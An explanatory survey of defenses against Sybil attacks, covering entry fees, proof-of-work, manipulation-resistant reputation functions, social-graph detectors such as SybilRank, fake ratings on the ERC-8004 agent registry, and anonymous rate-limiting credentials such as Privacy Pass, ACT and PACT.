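Friedman and Resnick's model leaves out stockpiling because each player uses one name at a time. Their dues are harder to evade by stockpiling, since newcomers meet the dues by letting veterans cheat them, and a party with many names would have to take those losses under each one. Dues work better against a stockpile if a party can't use the same resource to cover two names at once.

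Even a requirement to build up a record may be cheap to meet. An operator could create 50 keys today and have an agent use each one to place a small, genuine order every month. After a year, the operator would have 50 customer identities with clean records, as well as the goods it paid for. A shop could make this more expensive by requiring a deposit from each new customer.

### Fees and names issued once

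The first of Friedman and Resnick's two remedies is to charge an entry fee for each new name. Newcomers can then get full trust from the start, because a cheater would have to pay again to return under a new name. Unlike a slow registration process, a fee also wastes nothing, since somebody receives the money.

But a fee hurts some people more than others. In the paper's example, money matters one-hundredth as much to wealthy players as to poor ones, so the fee must be at least 100 to outweigh a wealthy player's gain of 1 from cheating. A poor player who expects to stay for ten rounds can earn only about 10, so that fee would keep honest poor players out. A deposit is easier on honest participants if they eventually get it back, but someone has to decide who forfeits it.

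The second remedy is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. A trusted intermediary issues each person at most one per arena, such as a single auction site. Other players distrust anyone who uses an ordinary free name. This doesn't harm honest newcomers as long as they can all get one of these identifiers.

A blind signature lets the intermediary sign an identifier without learning whose it is. Friedman and Resnick compare it to an envelope with carbon paper inside. The applicant puts a new identifier in the envelope and signs the outside with their real name. After checking that this person hasn't applied before, the intermediary signs the outside too, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the identifier. The applicant then takes out a signed identifier that the intermediary has never seen. Personhood credentials develop the same idea.

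This still requires a central authority, because the intermediary has to know that two applications come from different people. Someone could apply with a relative's identity. Using one identifier across many sites makes a ban more effective, but it also lets others link more of its holder's activity.

### Computing power as a price

A site can also require computing time for each identity, which needs no payment system. *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) proposed that an email program should have to compute a moderately hard function for each message before the recipient's program would accept it. This "pricing function" must be easy to check, and a thousand messages must take about a thousand times as much work as one. The proposal was an early form of proof-of-work, the method that Anubis uses.

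Dwork and Naor intended the method for controlling access to any shared resource, which can include identities. In 2003, Abadi, Burrows and colleagues wrote in *Moderately Hard, Memory-bound Functions* that Microsoft might use their version to control account creation on its Passport service.

Suppose a site requires ten seconds of computation for each new identity. One machine can then create at most 8,640 identities a day, but a banned operator needs only one to return. The requirement also limits how fast a party can create identities but not how many it can accumulate, for the reason given in Lemma 2.

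Harder puzzles delay customers with slow hardware more than attackers with fast machines. Abadi and colleagues pointed out that a computation that took a few seconds on a new PC could take a minute on an old one and several minutes on a handheld device. If an attacker's machine is 100 times as fast as the slowest customer's, a puzzle that takes the attacker one minute takes that customer 100 minutes. This factor of 100 is the ratio ρ from Lemma 1.

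Abadi and colleagues tried to narrow the gap between fast and slow computers with puzzles that depend on how quickly a computer can fetch data from memory. Among machines built in the previous five years, this speed typically differed by no more than a factor of two, and almost always by less than four. They hoped that fast systems would solve such puzzles only 2 to 10 times as fast as slow ones, instead of 10 to 100 times. Slow computers would then be at less of a disadvantage, but an attacker could still solve another puzzle for each new name. Proof-of-work also has a drawback that fees don't. As Dwork and Naor acknowledged, the computation serves no purpose except deterrence.

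### Scores that fake identities cannot inflate

Besides using a fresh identity to escape a bad record, a party can use extra identities to create a good one by having them rate each other highly. To study this, researchers treat ratings as a network in which each identity is a point and each rating is an arrow from one point to another. A reputation function computes a score for every identity from this network.

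Many such functions are symmetric. As Traupman explains, this means that relabeling the points doesn't change the scores. Only the pattern of ratings matters, not whose ratings they are. PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages by their links, is symmetric in this sense.

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof. For example, an attacker could create one fake identity for every member of the network and copy all the members' ratings of each other. A symmetric function has to score the two identical halves of the resulting network alike, so the attacker's copy of the most trusted member ties with the original. According to Loiseau, no symmetric function can protect its ranking even against attackers who add just one identity.

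Some asymmetric functions avoid this because they start from identities that the judge already trusts. One, max-flow, treats ratings as pipes of different widths and calculates how much trust can flow from the judge to each identity. Suppose the judge is a shop that rates a payment company 10, the company rates the attacker 3, and nobody else trusts the attacker. The attacker can add a thousand fake identities that give each other perfect ratings, but none of them can score more than 3, because any trust from the shop has to reach them through the pipe between the company and the attacker.

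Max-flow doesn't fully protect rankings. An attacker might overtake a rival by no longer passing trust on to that rival. Loiseau lists another asymmetric function, PathRank, that prevents extra identities from improving an attacker's score or rank.

*Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) points out that an attacker may profit without a higher score. Under max-flow, each of the thousand fake identities can have a score of 3. If the shop offers one discounted item to every agent that scores at least 2, the attacker can buy a thousand. The paper therefore proposes a stricter test that compares the total gain of all an attacker's identities with what the attacker has contributed.

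A score that starts from a shop's own contacts also gives zero to both an honest new agent that none of those contacts have dealt with and a banned agent with a new key. Different shops will give the same agent different scores, so this approach can't produce a universal trust rating. A small shop with few contacts could start from a list such as Cloudflare's, but it would then be relying on a central authority again.

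These results don't rule out every robust reputation system. For example, *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) presents one with a strong guarantee under very pessimistic assumptions about its users.

### When an agent's identity is just a key pair

Douceur suggested a hash of a public key as a simple form of identity, because nobody can forge it and it persists from one contact to the next. Agents that sign with key pairs get the same benefits. But two keys may still belong to the same party, because anyone can generate another key pair in a fraction of a second.

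A key is enough for a site that wants to reward a good record, because the holder has a reason to keep using it, but a holder with a bad record has a reason to abandon the key. Limits on each key have the same weakness as bans. If a site allows ten requests per minute per key, an operator with a hundred keys can make a thousand. In a vote among agents, the same operator would have a hundred votes.

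In *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, Prost (2026) similarly concludes that rate limits in a network whose members identify themselves by keys work only if identities take money or effort to create. Prost's design adds several routes of entry, stakes for members who vouch for others, and a probation period. So far it exists only as a specification with simulations on synthetic data.

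How much this matters depends on who controls admission. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes agents that one organization governs, agents that operate under rules shared by several organizations, and agents in open environments with no central authority. Douceur's result is a serious obstacle in open environments. In the other two settings, an organization can refuse to register a second key for the same party if it can tell who is applying.

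Web Bot Auth deters banned operators slightly better than a bare key does, because a new domain costs a little money. For the shop that banned an operator for cancelling orders, this deterrent is enough only if the operator expects to gain less than the price of a domain by coming back. The shop could ask customers with unfamiliar domains to pay in advance, and keep part of the payment if they cancel. This would make using each new identity more expensive, even for an operator with a stockpile of old domains that the shop had never dealt with, but honest new customers would face the same terms.

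## How well have Sybil defenses worked on real networks and agent registries?

Fees and deposits limit fake identities by charging for them, but honest newcomers have to pay too. Some computer scientists hoped to avoid this by relying on friendships, which honest people already have. An attacker can open thousands of accounts alone, but can't easily get thousands of real people to befriend those accounts.

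### How friendships can limit fake accounts

*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) treats a social network as a graph in which each point is an identity and each link is a trust relationship. An attacker can create any number of fake identities and link them to each other, but a link between a fake and an honest person, called an attack edge, requires that person's consent. If attack edges are rare, even a very large group of fakes has few connections to everyone else.

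Random walks can reveal such a bridge. A random walk starts at one person and repeatedly moves to a random friend of the current person. In a well-connected network, where the walk ends up soon stops depending on where it started. Researchers call a network of n people fast mixing if this takes a number of steps proportional to log n. But a short walk rarely crosses a narrow bridge. If there are g attack edges, a walk of l steps from a random honest person crosses one with probability at most gl/n. With a million honest people, 1,000 attack edges and 10 steps, that limit is 1 percent.

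SybilGuard lets any participant judge a stranger this way without a central authority. Each participant decides in advance which link a walk will leave by, based on the link it arrives on. Two walks that cross a link in the same direction therefore follow the same path from then on. A participant accepts a stranger only if their walks meet and the stranger has registered a key at the meeting point. All the fakes' walks that cross one attack edge follow the same path and differ only in how many steps they have left. Each of these walks has room for one key, so an attack edge can't bring in more fakes than a walk has steps.

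SybilGuard needs long walks, which makes this limit loose. Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, in *SybilLimit*, tightened it by using many short walks instead of one long one. Their protocol also registers keys on links instead of at people, as the survey *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* (2013) explains. The number of fakes per attack edge then grows only with log n. For a simulated network of a million honest people, the two protocols compare as follows:

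| | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes accepted per attack edge | About 2,000 | About 10 |
| Attack edges at which the guarantee ends | About 15,000 | About 100,000 |
| Attack edges an attacker needs to outnumber honest people | About 500 | Nearly 100,000 |

Yu and colleagues also proved that no defense based on mixing time can do much better. Under any such defense, each attack edge lets in at least a constant number of fakes.

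A company that runs a social network can see the whole graph, so it can use a simpler method. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues designed one called SybilRank in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*. The company divides a fixed amount of trust among some users it knows to be real. At each step, every user passes on all their trust in equal shares to their friends. After about log n steps, where n is the number of users, the company divides each user's trust by their number of friends and inspects the accounts with the lowest results.

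Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl are all friends with each other, and so are three fakes called X, Y and Z. Carl has accepted a friend request from X, which creates the only attack edge. The company knows that Ann is real and gives her one unit of trust.

| User | Friends | Trust after three steps | Trust per friend after three steps | Trust per friend in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.071 |
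| Ben | 2 | 0.292 | 0.146 | 0.071 |
| Carl | 3 | 0.347 | 0.116 | 0.071 |
| X | 3 | 0.083 | 0.028 | 0.071 |
| Y | 2 | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.071 |
| Z | 2 | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.071 |

After three steps, every real user has at least three times as much trust per friend as any fake. If the company kept the process running, everyone would end up with the same amount per friend, and the ranking would be useless.

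### Fakes with real friends

These methods assume that honest people form one well-connected region and that fakes have few links to it. Yu and colleagues tested the first assumption on data from Friendster, LiveJournal and a database of computer science papers, and found that random walks mixed within 10 to 20 steps on networks of up to nearly a million people. But later measurements by Mohaisen and colleagues, cited in *iPersea* (2014), showed that many real social networks mix more slowly than the defenses assume.

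*An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*, published by Viswanath, Post and colleagues in 2010, showed why slow mixing is a problem. Despite their differences, the existing defenses all worked by finding the community around a trusted user. Networks with clear communities are therefore more vulnerable, and attackers can do more damage by choosing carefully whom to befriend. If the trusted users all live in one city, the defenses may also struggle to tell an honest group of friends in a remote village from a group of fakes, because few links connect either group to the city.

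The second assumption did not hold on Renren, then China's largest social network, with 120 million users. In *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011) studied about 660,000 accounts that Renren had banned as fake. It was the first large study of how real fake accounts behave, since earlier tests had added simulated ones to real social networks. More than 70 percent of the banned accounts had no link to any other fake.

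Most of the others belonged to one group of 63,541 accounts. The group had 134,941 links among its own accounts and 9.8 million links to real users (attack edges), or about 155 attack edges per account. Even if SybilLimit's figure of ten fakes per attack edge held on a network this large, this group's attack edges alone would have allowed nearly 100 million fakes.

The links between fakes were mostly accidental. Attackers used software, including one $37 program, to find popular users, who are more likely to accept requests from strangers. Some fakes had become popular themselves, so the software sometimes sent them requests from other fakes.

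Renren's users accepted 26 percent of friend requests from fake accounts, compared with 79 percent of requests from normal users. The fakes made up for this by sending far more requests. The friends they gained also rarely knew each other, since the software had picked them from all over the network.

Yang and colleagues built a detector from these three differences. On 2,000 accounts that volunteers had checked by hand, simple thresholds caught 98.7 percent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of the real users. Across all of Renren, a 0.5 percent error rate would wrongly flag 600,000 people, though the deployed version adjusted its thresholds as it ran. Renren's administrators used the detector to ban about 100,000 accounts between August 2010 and February 2011.

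Facebook data supports the same approach. *Friend or Faux* (2020) presents SybilEdge, a detector that uses differences in how people respond to friend requests from fake and real users. SybilEdge reached an AUC above 0.9 on new accounts that had sent only a few requests. An attacker could evade such detectors by sending fewer requests and choosing recipients more carefully, but each fake account would take longer to gain friends.

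### SybilRank at Tuenti

SybilRank did much better on Tuenti than the Renren study would suggest. Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, had 11 million users and 14 full-time employees dealing with fake accounts. They mostly checked accounts that other users had reported, and only about 5 percent of those were fake. By contrast, about 90 percent of the 200,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked lowest were fake, as were nearly all of the lowest 50,000. Cao and colleagues estimate that the ranking let Tuenti find 18 times as many fakes in the same time.

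Cao and colleagues responded to the Renren results by noting, correctly, that SybilRank doesn't need fakes to cluster, only to have few links to real users. But the large group of fakes on Renren had many such links. Cao and colleagues designed SybilRank to catch fakes that are created in bulk, with too little effort to befriend many real people, and Tuenti apparently had plenty of those. The Tuenti results don't show how many fakes had enough real friends to escape the bottom of the list.

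A later test at Tuenti suggests that SybilRank's success didn't last. Boshmaf (2016) compared it with Íntegro, a system that also predicts which real users are likely to befriend fakes. Those predictions help because a link to someone who accepts every stranger is weak evidence that an account is real. Íntegro's precision, the share of flagged accounts that were fake, was up to ten times as high as SybilRank's. Precision can't exceed 100 percent, so SybilRank's must have been around 10 percent or lower in at least part of the comparison. Fakes at Tuenti may have gained more real friends since the first test, or the two tests may have covered different parts of the ranking.

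Even when SybilRank worked well, Tuenti's staff still decided whether to ban each account and used SybilRank only to choose which ones to check first. Cao and colleagues thought automatic classifiers made too many mistakes to ban users without human review, since users react very badly to a wrongful suspension. An agent registry with no central operator would have nobody to review accounts.

### Accounts for sale

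Attackers can buy accounts instead of building them up. Cao and colleagues mention a report that 1.5 million fake or compromised Facebook accounts were on sale in February 2010. A compromised account, which is one stolen from its owner, comes with the owner's friends, so Yu and colleagues count it as a fake in SybilLimit's guarantee. Stealing the account of someone with 150 honest friends creates 150 attack edges, enough to get about 1,500 fakes accepted.

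Yu and colleagues also considered two simple ways to make accounts harder to open, but expected neither to help much. A site could allow only one account per IP address, but attackers can steal addresses in many ranges. It could require a CAPTCHA, but an attacker can post the same puzzle on another website and have its visitors solve it for free.

Google's text-message checks seem to have worked better, but anyone who controls a thousand phone numbers can pass such a check a thousand times.

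### Fake reviews on an agent registry

ERC-8004 is a protocol for registering and rating AI agents on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. It launched on Ethereum on January 29, 2026, and soon spread to other blockchains. Anyone can register an agent or rate one, and nobody checks whether two addresses belong to the same person. This makes it close to the kind of network Douceur described.

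In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to May 13, 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents, most of them placeholders. Only 3 percent of the agents on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service.

The contract that stores the ratings enforces one rule against fake reviews: an agent's owner or operator can't rate the agent. An owner can get around this by rating the agent from a new address. The median fee for a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains.

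Xiong and colleagues looked for fake reviewers by tracing the first payment to each reviewer's address back to its source and flagging reviewers who shared a source. A new address is empty, so someone has to send it currency before it can pay fees. If Bob's address got its first funds from Alice's, and Carol's got its first funds from Bob's, all three would belong to the same group.

| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged | Ratings flagged | Rated agents with a flagged rating | Rated agents with only flagged ratings |
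|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 41.4% | 26.4% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 96.3% | 81.4% | 77.9% |
| Base | 90.6% | 92.6% | 96.2% | 86.8% |

Ethereum looks the least affected, but its fake ratings were concentrated on agents that customers might use. Among the 253 rated Ethereum agents with a valid file and a listed service, 205 (81 percent) had flagged ratings. Of these, 61 had only flagged ratings. The other 144 had both kinds, and removing the flagged ones lowered their scores by a median of 15.9 points, where most ratings fell between 0 and 100.

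On the other two blockchains, the flagged ratings didn't usually inflate scores. Removing them raised the median mixed case by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain and barely changed it on Base. Xiong and colleagues think much of this activity came from programs that rated agents in bulk.

A shared source of money doesn't prove that one person controls a group of reviewers, because unrelated people who withdraw money from the same cryptocurrency exchange might also share a first funder. In some cases, the reviewers' behavior strengthens the evidence of coordination. On BNB Smart Chain, one funder funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all ratings on that blockchain. On Base, one operator funded 80 addresses through a smart contract, which is a program that runs on a blockchain. Each address gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction.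 The main test ignores addresses first funded by smart contracts, so it can also miss groups like this one.

### Why the reviews were so easy to fake

The protocol offers a simple average of an agent's ratings and barely restricts their size. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, someone can move the average to any target τ with a single rating of

(n + 1)τ − nm.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its score to zero.

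Capping ratings at 100 would stop this trick, but an attacker could still add several perfect ratings. Raising the average of n ratings from m to τ would take n(τ − m)/(100 − τ) perfect ratings, rounded up. For example, an agent with four ratings that average 80 would need four perfect ratings to reach 90. In practice, the median agent on each blockchain needed just one, because most agents have very few ratings.

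Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median or trimmed average and limiting how much each reviewer can contribute. A median is harder to move than an average when there are many honest ratings. But it would hardly help an agent with two honest ratings, since a few fake ones would outnumber them. The researchers therefore also recommend requiring proof that a reviewer has paid for or used the agent's services.

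Someone has to check the proof of payment. The protocol already lets reviewers attach evidence of payment but doesn't verify it. On Base, the researchers flagged 92.6 percent of the ratings with a claimed payment, the same share as among ratings without evidence.

How much harm these ratings did is unclear. According to the protocol's specification, unfiltered averages are vulnerable to Sybil attacks, and other services are expected to provide better scores. Xiong and colleagues did not try to show that fake ratings cost anyone money, but they found that manipulation was cheap compared with what agents earned. On Base, the median agent whose payments they could trace had received $0.70, 259 times the cost of one rating.

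Some proposals for ranking agents depend on fakes being easier to spot than those on Renren and Base. In *Internet 3.0*, Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025) expect fake agents to form tight clusters that suddenly start calling each other, which a marketplace could notice and investigate. But the fakes on Renren mostly didn't cluster, and the 80 reviewers on Base had no need to deal with each other. The proposal also gives new identities little influence at first, but an attacker could get around this by stockpiling identities until they are older. So far, the proposal has been tested only in simulations.

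### One owner with many agents

One owner can have legitimate reasons for holding many identities. A company might run 50 agents for 50 different tasks and give each its own identity to make it easier to see which one malfunctioned. This becomes a Sybil attack if the agents pose as 50 independent customers or reviewers.

On Ethereum, the top 1 percent of addresses owned 58.5 percent of the agents registered through ERC-8004, but part of this concentration has innocent explanations. An address associated with the Nookplot platform received 6,975 agent identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. Another platform, Olas, kept 605 identities in a shared contract, each linked to a different service. Xiong and colleagues conclude that platforms can register many identities without operating the agents.

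A rule of one agent per owner would therefore block a lot of legitimate use. A registry could instead let an owner have many agents but count them as one party for purposes such as votes, ratings and rate limits. Xiong and colleagues recommend a similar approach for ratings. They would limit the influence of each person or organization, using either a verified identity or a shared source of money as a guide. Owners who knew about the funding check could evade it by funding each address from a different source. The check could also penalize unrelated customers of the same exchange.

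### Ratings backed by payments

Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues (2012) distinguish Sybil detection, which tries to identify fake identities, from Sybil tolerance, which limits what an attacker can gain from them. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a rating system for agents that sell services, takes the second approach. It uses payments that agents have already made, so nobody has to write reviews or prove who they are. Its designers work at Circle, which issues USDC, the digital dollar that agents used for most of these payments.

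One dataset covers 66 million payments that 162,882 buyers made between March 23 and August 26, 2026, through x402, a protocol that lets agents pay for online services automatically. The payments totaled only $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

Anduin's basic version uses max-flow, which treats trust as a flow through pipes, with payments setting the width of each pipe. Suppose a buyer has paid a weather service $4 and wants to know whether to try a map service. Another customer has paid the weather service $3 and the map service $2. Trust can flow from the buyer to the weather service, to the other customer, and then to the map service. The narrowest pipe is $2 wide, so the map service gets a rating of 2.

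An attacker who owns the map service can create a thousand fake customers who pay it large sums, because the money comes back to the attacker. But those customers affect the rating only if they also pay the weather service, and the attacker doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues proved that an attacker who spends m dollars at the buyer's existing providers can't get a rating above m, however many fake customers it creates.

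Plain max-flow often gives several providers the same score, so the researchers designed two other versions that give more credit when several customers have chosen the same provider. They tested all three on 813 buyers who later paid a provider they hadn't used before. The table shows how often each method ranked that provider first, and how much an attacker would have to spend to reach first place or the top 25 for all 813 buyers.

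| Method | Next provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-25 place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all of a provider's customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Count customers who share a provider with the buyer | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Add up what those customers spent | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Anduin, plain max-flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Anduin, summed version | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
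| Anduin, amplified version | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The amplified version predicted buyers' choices about as well as counting shared customers, and first place cost 23 times as much. The $8,259 equaled 20 percent of what the 813 buyers had spent in the previous 90 days. An attacker could also target a single buyer. Reaching first place for the largest buyer, who had spent $12,612, would have cost only $291.

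These costs are calculated, not observed in real attacks, and they are based on a small part of the market. Most of the initial 136,646 buyers made no further payments in the 30 days after the cutoff. Anduin gives new buyers no ratings, and new providers get none until another customer has tried them.

The proof also assumes that the attacker doesn't own any service the buyer already uses. Otherwise the attacker's fake customers could pay that service, and the attacker would get the money back. Plain max-flow would still limit the damage, because no more trust can flow through the service than the buyer has paid it. The other two versions don't have this limit, since each fake customer adds capacity. Because the median payment is one cent, an attacker might need only a cheap, useful service to attract the buyer.

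The stated costs may also be overestimates for some attackers, because money spent at honest providers buys real services that an attacker might be able to use or resell. Ramji and colleagues also tried counting the days on which a buyer had paid a provider, instead of the amount paid. This predicted choices slightly better, and an attacker without a stockpile of identities would have to wait as well as pay.

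### What an attacker cannot make alone

ERC-8004 counted ratings, which an attacker could produce alone for a few cents or less. The defenses that worked better depended on something an attacker had to get from other people. Renren's relied on strangers accepting friend requests, and strangers usually refused requests from fake accounts. SybilRank worked at Tuenti for as long as most fake accounts had few friends among real users. Anduin relies on payments to businesses that the attacker doesn't own.

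Each of these resources was scarce only under certain conditions. Fake accounts on Renren made up for refused friend requests by sending more, and an attacker who steals an account also gets its friend connections. Payments are probably the hardest of the three to fake, since an attacker has to spend money again for each increase in its rating. But no one has yet tested Anduin against attackers who are trying to beat it.

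None of these methods does much to stop a banned operator from returning, because the operator needs only one new identity and could build a payment record with purchases it wanted to make anyway.

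## Can identities be limited to a few per person without revealing the person?

A ban would be much harder to escape if each person could get only a few identities. A site could enforce this limit by asking every visitor for a passport, but then it would know who each visitor is. Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime identifiers avoid this problem, but they depend on a central intermediary.

Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) describes a "rate limit trilemma" in which a system for controlling access can be decentralized, anonymous or accountable, but only two of the three.

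### Is the trilemma a theorem?

Today's web is mostly decentralized and anonymous, so a blocked visitor can come back with a new account. "Log in with" buttons make visitors accountable, but a third party learns which sites they use. In Cloudflare's view, no widely deployed system has yet made the same party both anonymous and accountable, and a system that did would probably need governance and enforcement.

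Cloudflare doesn't prove the trilemma or define its three properties precisely, so the trilemma is an observation rather than a theorem. Whether it can be proved depends on what "decentralized" means. If it means that nobody vouches for newcomers, Douceur's lemmas come close to proving it, because one party can then present many identities and banning any of them achieves little.

If decentralization only means having many independent issuers, a system can be decentralized, anonymous and accountable to some degree. Suppose ten issuers each give every person one anonymous identifier. A site that accepts all ten issuers has to expect up to ten identities per person, but it can reduce that to two by accepting only two issuers. Accountability gets weaker with each issuer the site accepts, but it doesn't disappear. Cloudflare's own plans rely on this looser meaning, since the company considers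 decentralization mandatory on the open web and is helping to develop credentials meant to be both anonymous and accountable.

### Tokens that nobody can trace

The cryptographer David Chaum began working on anonymous credentials in the 1980s, as *Anonymous credentials an illustrated primer* (2026) recounts. Privacy Pass is a widely used descendant of that work. It was created in 2018 to spare users of Tor, an anonymity network, some of Cloudflare's CAPTCHAs, according to Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026).

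Privacy Pass has four roles. An attester checks something about a visitor, such as whether they solved a CAPTCHA. An issuer that trusts the attester then signs a batch of tokens. The client, usually a browser, stores the tokens and redeems one when a website requests one. The website, or origin, decides which issuers to trust.

One version of Privacy Pass uses blind signatures based on RSA, a common form of public-key cryptography. Apart from some padding that makes it secure in practice, it works as follows. The issuer publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third number, d, secret. The client picks a random token t and a random blinding number r, and sends the issuer

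b = t · rᵉ mod N.

The issuer returns bᵈ mod N, which equals tᵈ · r mod N. The client divides this by r to get tᵈ, the issuer's signature on t. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power e, which gives t again.

Suppose N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7. For a token of 5 and a blinding number of 2, the client sends 5 × 2³ = 40, which is 7 modulo 33. The issuer returns 7⁷ mod 33 = 28, and the client divides this by the blinding number to get the signature, 14. A website can confirm that 14³ mod 33 = 5. The issuer sees only 7 and 28, and the website sees only 5 and 14. The issuer and website can't match these numbers even if they share their records, because other tokens could have produced the same 7, such as a token of 2 with a blinding number of 26.

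The same property makes it hard to withdraw tokens. If a client gets 100 tokens and starts abusing a site after spending two, the issuer can't cancel the other 98, because it doesn't know which ones they are. It can change its signing key, but that cancels everyone else's tokens too.

Tokens also limit abuse only if a client can't keep getting more of them. Apple's Private Access Tokens, which use Privacy Pass, solve this with device attestation, in which a device proves to its manufacturer that it is genuine and runs approved software. An attacker who wants more tokens has to buy more devices. Mozilla objects that this would make web access depend on expensive hardware from a few companies. The design also protects users' privacy only if two of the parties that run it don't collude.

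### Credentials that a site can stop renewing

Ordinary Privacy Pass needs a separate token for every visit. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun and Wood, 2026) specifies a credential (ARC) that a client can use up to a fixed number of times without anyone being able to link the uses. The client contacts the issuer less often, but the issuer still can't cut it off before it reaches the limit.

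Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) fix that by making each use depend on the last. An ACT credential contains a balance that the site can't see. Suppose a client has 100 credits and a request costs 10. The client spends its credential and provides a zero-knowledge proof that the balance is at least 10, which reveals nothing else about the balance. The site then returns a new credential worth 90. When the client uses the new credential, the site can't connect it to the old one.

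If the client misbehaves, the site doesn't return a new credential, which *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ACT* (2026) describes as dynamic revocation. A client also can't use the same credential for two requests at once, so a hundred agents couldn't share one at full speed. According to Schlesinger's slides, *Anonymous Credit Tokens*, Cloudflare and Google are exploring using the method to rate-limit AI agents.

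ACT doesn't limit how many credentials each party can start with, so something outside the cryptography has to.

### How PACT would work

On June 22, 2026, Cloudflare announced that it was developing Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* explains that PACT is based on the idea that bots do harm because they operate at scale. A site therefore only needs to know whether a visitor is within a reasonable rate limit, not who the visitor is.

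To keep attackers from resetting their allowance with new identities, PACT would tie each allowance to something scarce that people already have, such as a phone number, a paid subscription or an account in good standing. For a customer who visits a shop through a VPN (a service that hides the user's IP address), it would work like this:

1. The VPN company acts as an Anchor. It gives the subscriber's browser an Endorsement, which is a token much like those in Privacy Pass.
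2. When the customer first visits the shop, the browser exchanges the Endorsement for a Credential. The party that issues the Credential is the Moderator, which can be the shop itself or a service that many sites share.
3. On each visit, the browser presents the Credential. The Moderator learns only whether its hidden balance is high enough, and then raises the balance, lowers it or refuses to return a Credential.

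The Moderator also can't see which Anchor a customer used, only that it was one the Moderator trusts. Without this protection, a site could learn which other services a visitor uses, and that list could serve as a fingerprint.

Because the Anchor is hidden, the Moderator has to give all new Credentials the same initial allowance, which in practice has to suit the weakest Anchor. The Moderator also can't easily tell which Anchor is endorsing abusers. Mozilla proposes combining encrypted reports from many users into a score for each Anchor, but in the July draft of the architecture, the section on this feedback is only a note about what it should cover.

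*Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, a draft by Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026) of Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare, gives a formula for how much an abuser can do. If a Moderator cuts off a client after X requests per Endorsement, a client with E Endorsements can make X · E requests in total. For example, if a shop cuts off customers after 20 cancelled orders, an operator with Endorsements from a VPN company, an email provider and a phone company can cancel 60.

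The shop could reduce E by trusting fewer Anchors, but some honest customers would then have no usable Endorsement. A banned operator could also wait for new Endorsements. If Anchors endorse their customers again every month, the Moderator can't tell that a new Endorsement belongs to someone it has already cut off. PACT would therefore slow a banned operator down but not keep it out for good.

A stolen Anchor key would do more damage, because the thief could create unlimited Endorsements, which every Moderator that trusts the Anchor would accept.

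An AI agent can use PACT by carrying its user's Credentials, in which case the user loses access if the agent misbehaves. Alternatively, the agent's operator can become an Anchor and vouch for the agents it runs, which lets each site decide whether to accept that operator's agents.

PACT is at an early stage. The MoLE architecture is an individual draft that no IETF working group had adopted as of July, though the IETF has created a mailing list for the project. Mozilla acknowledges that the whole system still needs rigorous privacy and security analysis.

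### Rate limits without blocklists

Web Bot Auth instead gives each operator a lasting public name. The EFF, a digital rights group, warned in June that sites could use these names to block competitors, dissidents or anyone who hasn't paid for access. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes an alternative that uses MoLE. A bot registers with an Anchor, which might check that the bot's operator is a registered company, or charge a $100 fee. The bot can then prove to a site that the Anchor has endorsed it, without revealing which of the Anchor's bots it is.

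A bot could use one Endorsement to collect many Credentials from the same site. To prevent this, each proof includes a nullifier, which is a code computed from the Endorsement, the site's domain and the current time window. If the bot applies twice in one window, both proofs contain the same nullifier and the site rejects the second. The site can't tell from the nullifier which bot sent it, and other sites receive different nullifiers.

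A site can use this system to limit how many requests each bot makes or to admit only bots that meet certain conditions. But it can't keep a list of banned bots or audit a particular bot's behavior, because both require knowing which bot did what. Rescorla and Barnes intend this restriction to make it hard for sites to discriminate against individual bots.

The shop that wants to keep out a purchasing agent can refuse to renew the agent's Credential, but the agent's Endorsement produces a new nullifier in the next time window, so the agent can start again. A longer window would make bans last longer, but an honest bot that lost its Credential would also wait longer for another. Rescorla and Barnes add that a bot can obtain several Endorsements if registration is cheap and the checks are lax.

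They expect Anchors to assess bots. But the shop can't tell the Anchor which of its bots cancelled the orders, so the Anchor would have to find out some other way.

### One credential per person

A permanent ban requires a lasting identity. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes one that wouldn't reveal its owner. A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person, and each issuer gives a person at most one. When the holder uses it, each service sees a different pseudonym. Services can't link these pseudonyms to each other or to the person, even if they cooperate with the issuer.

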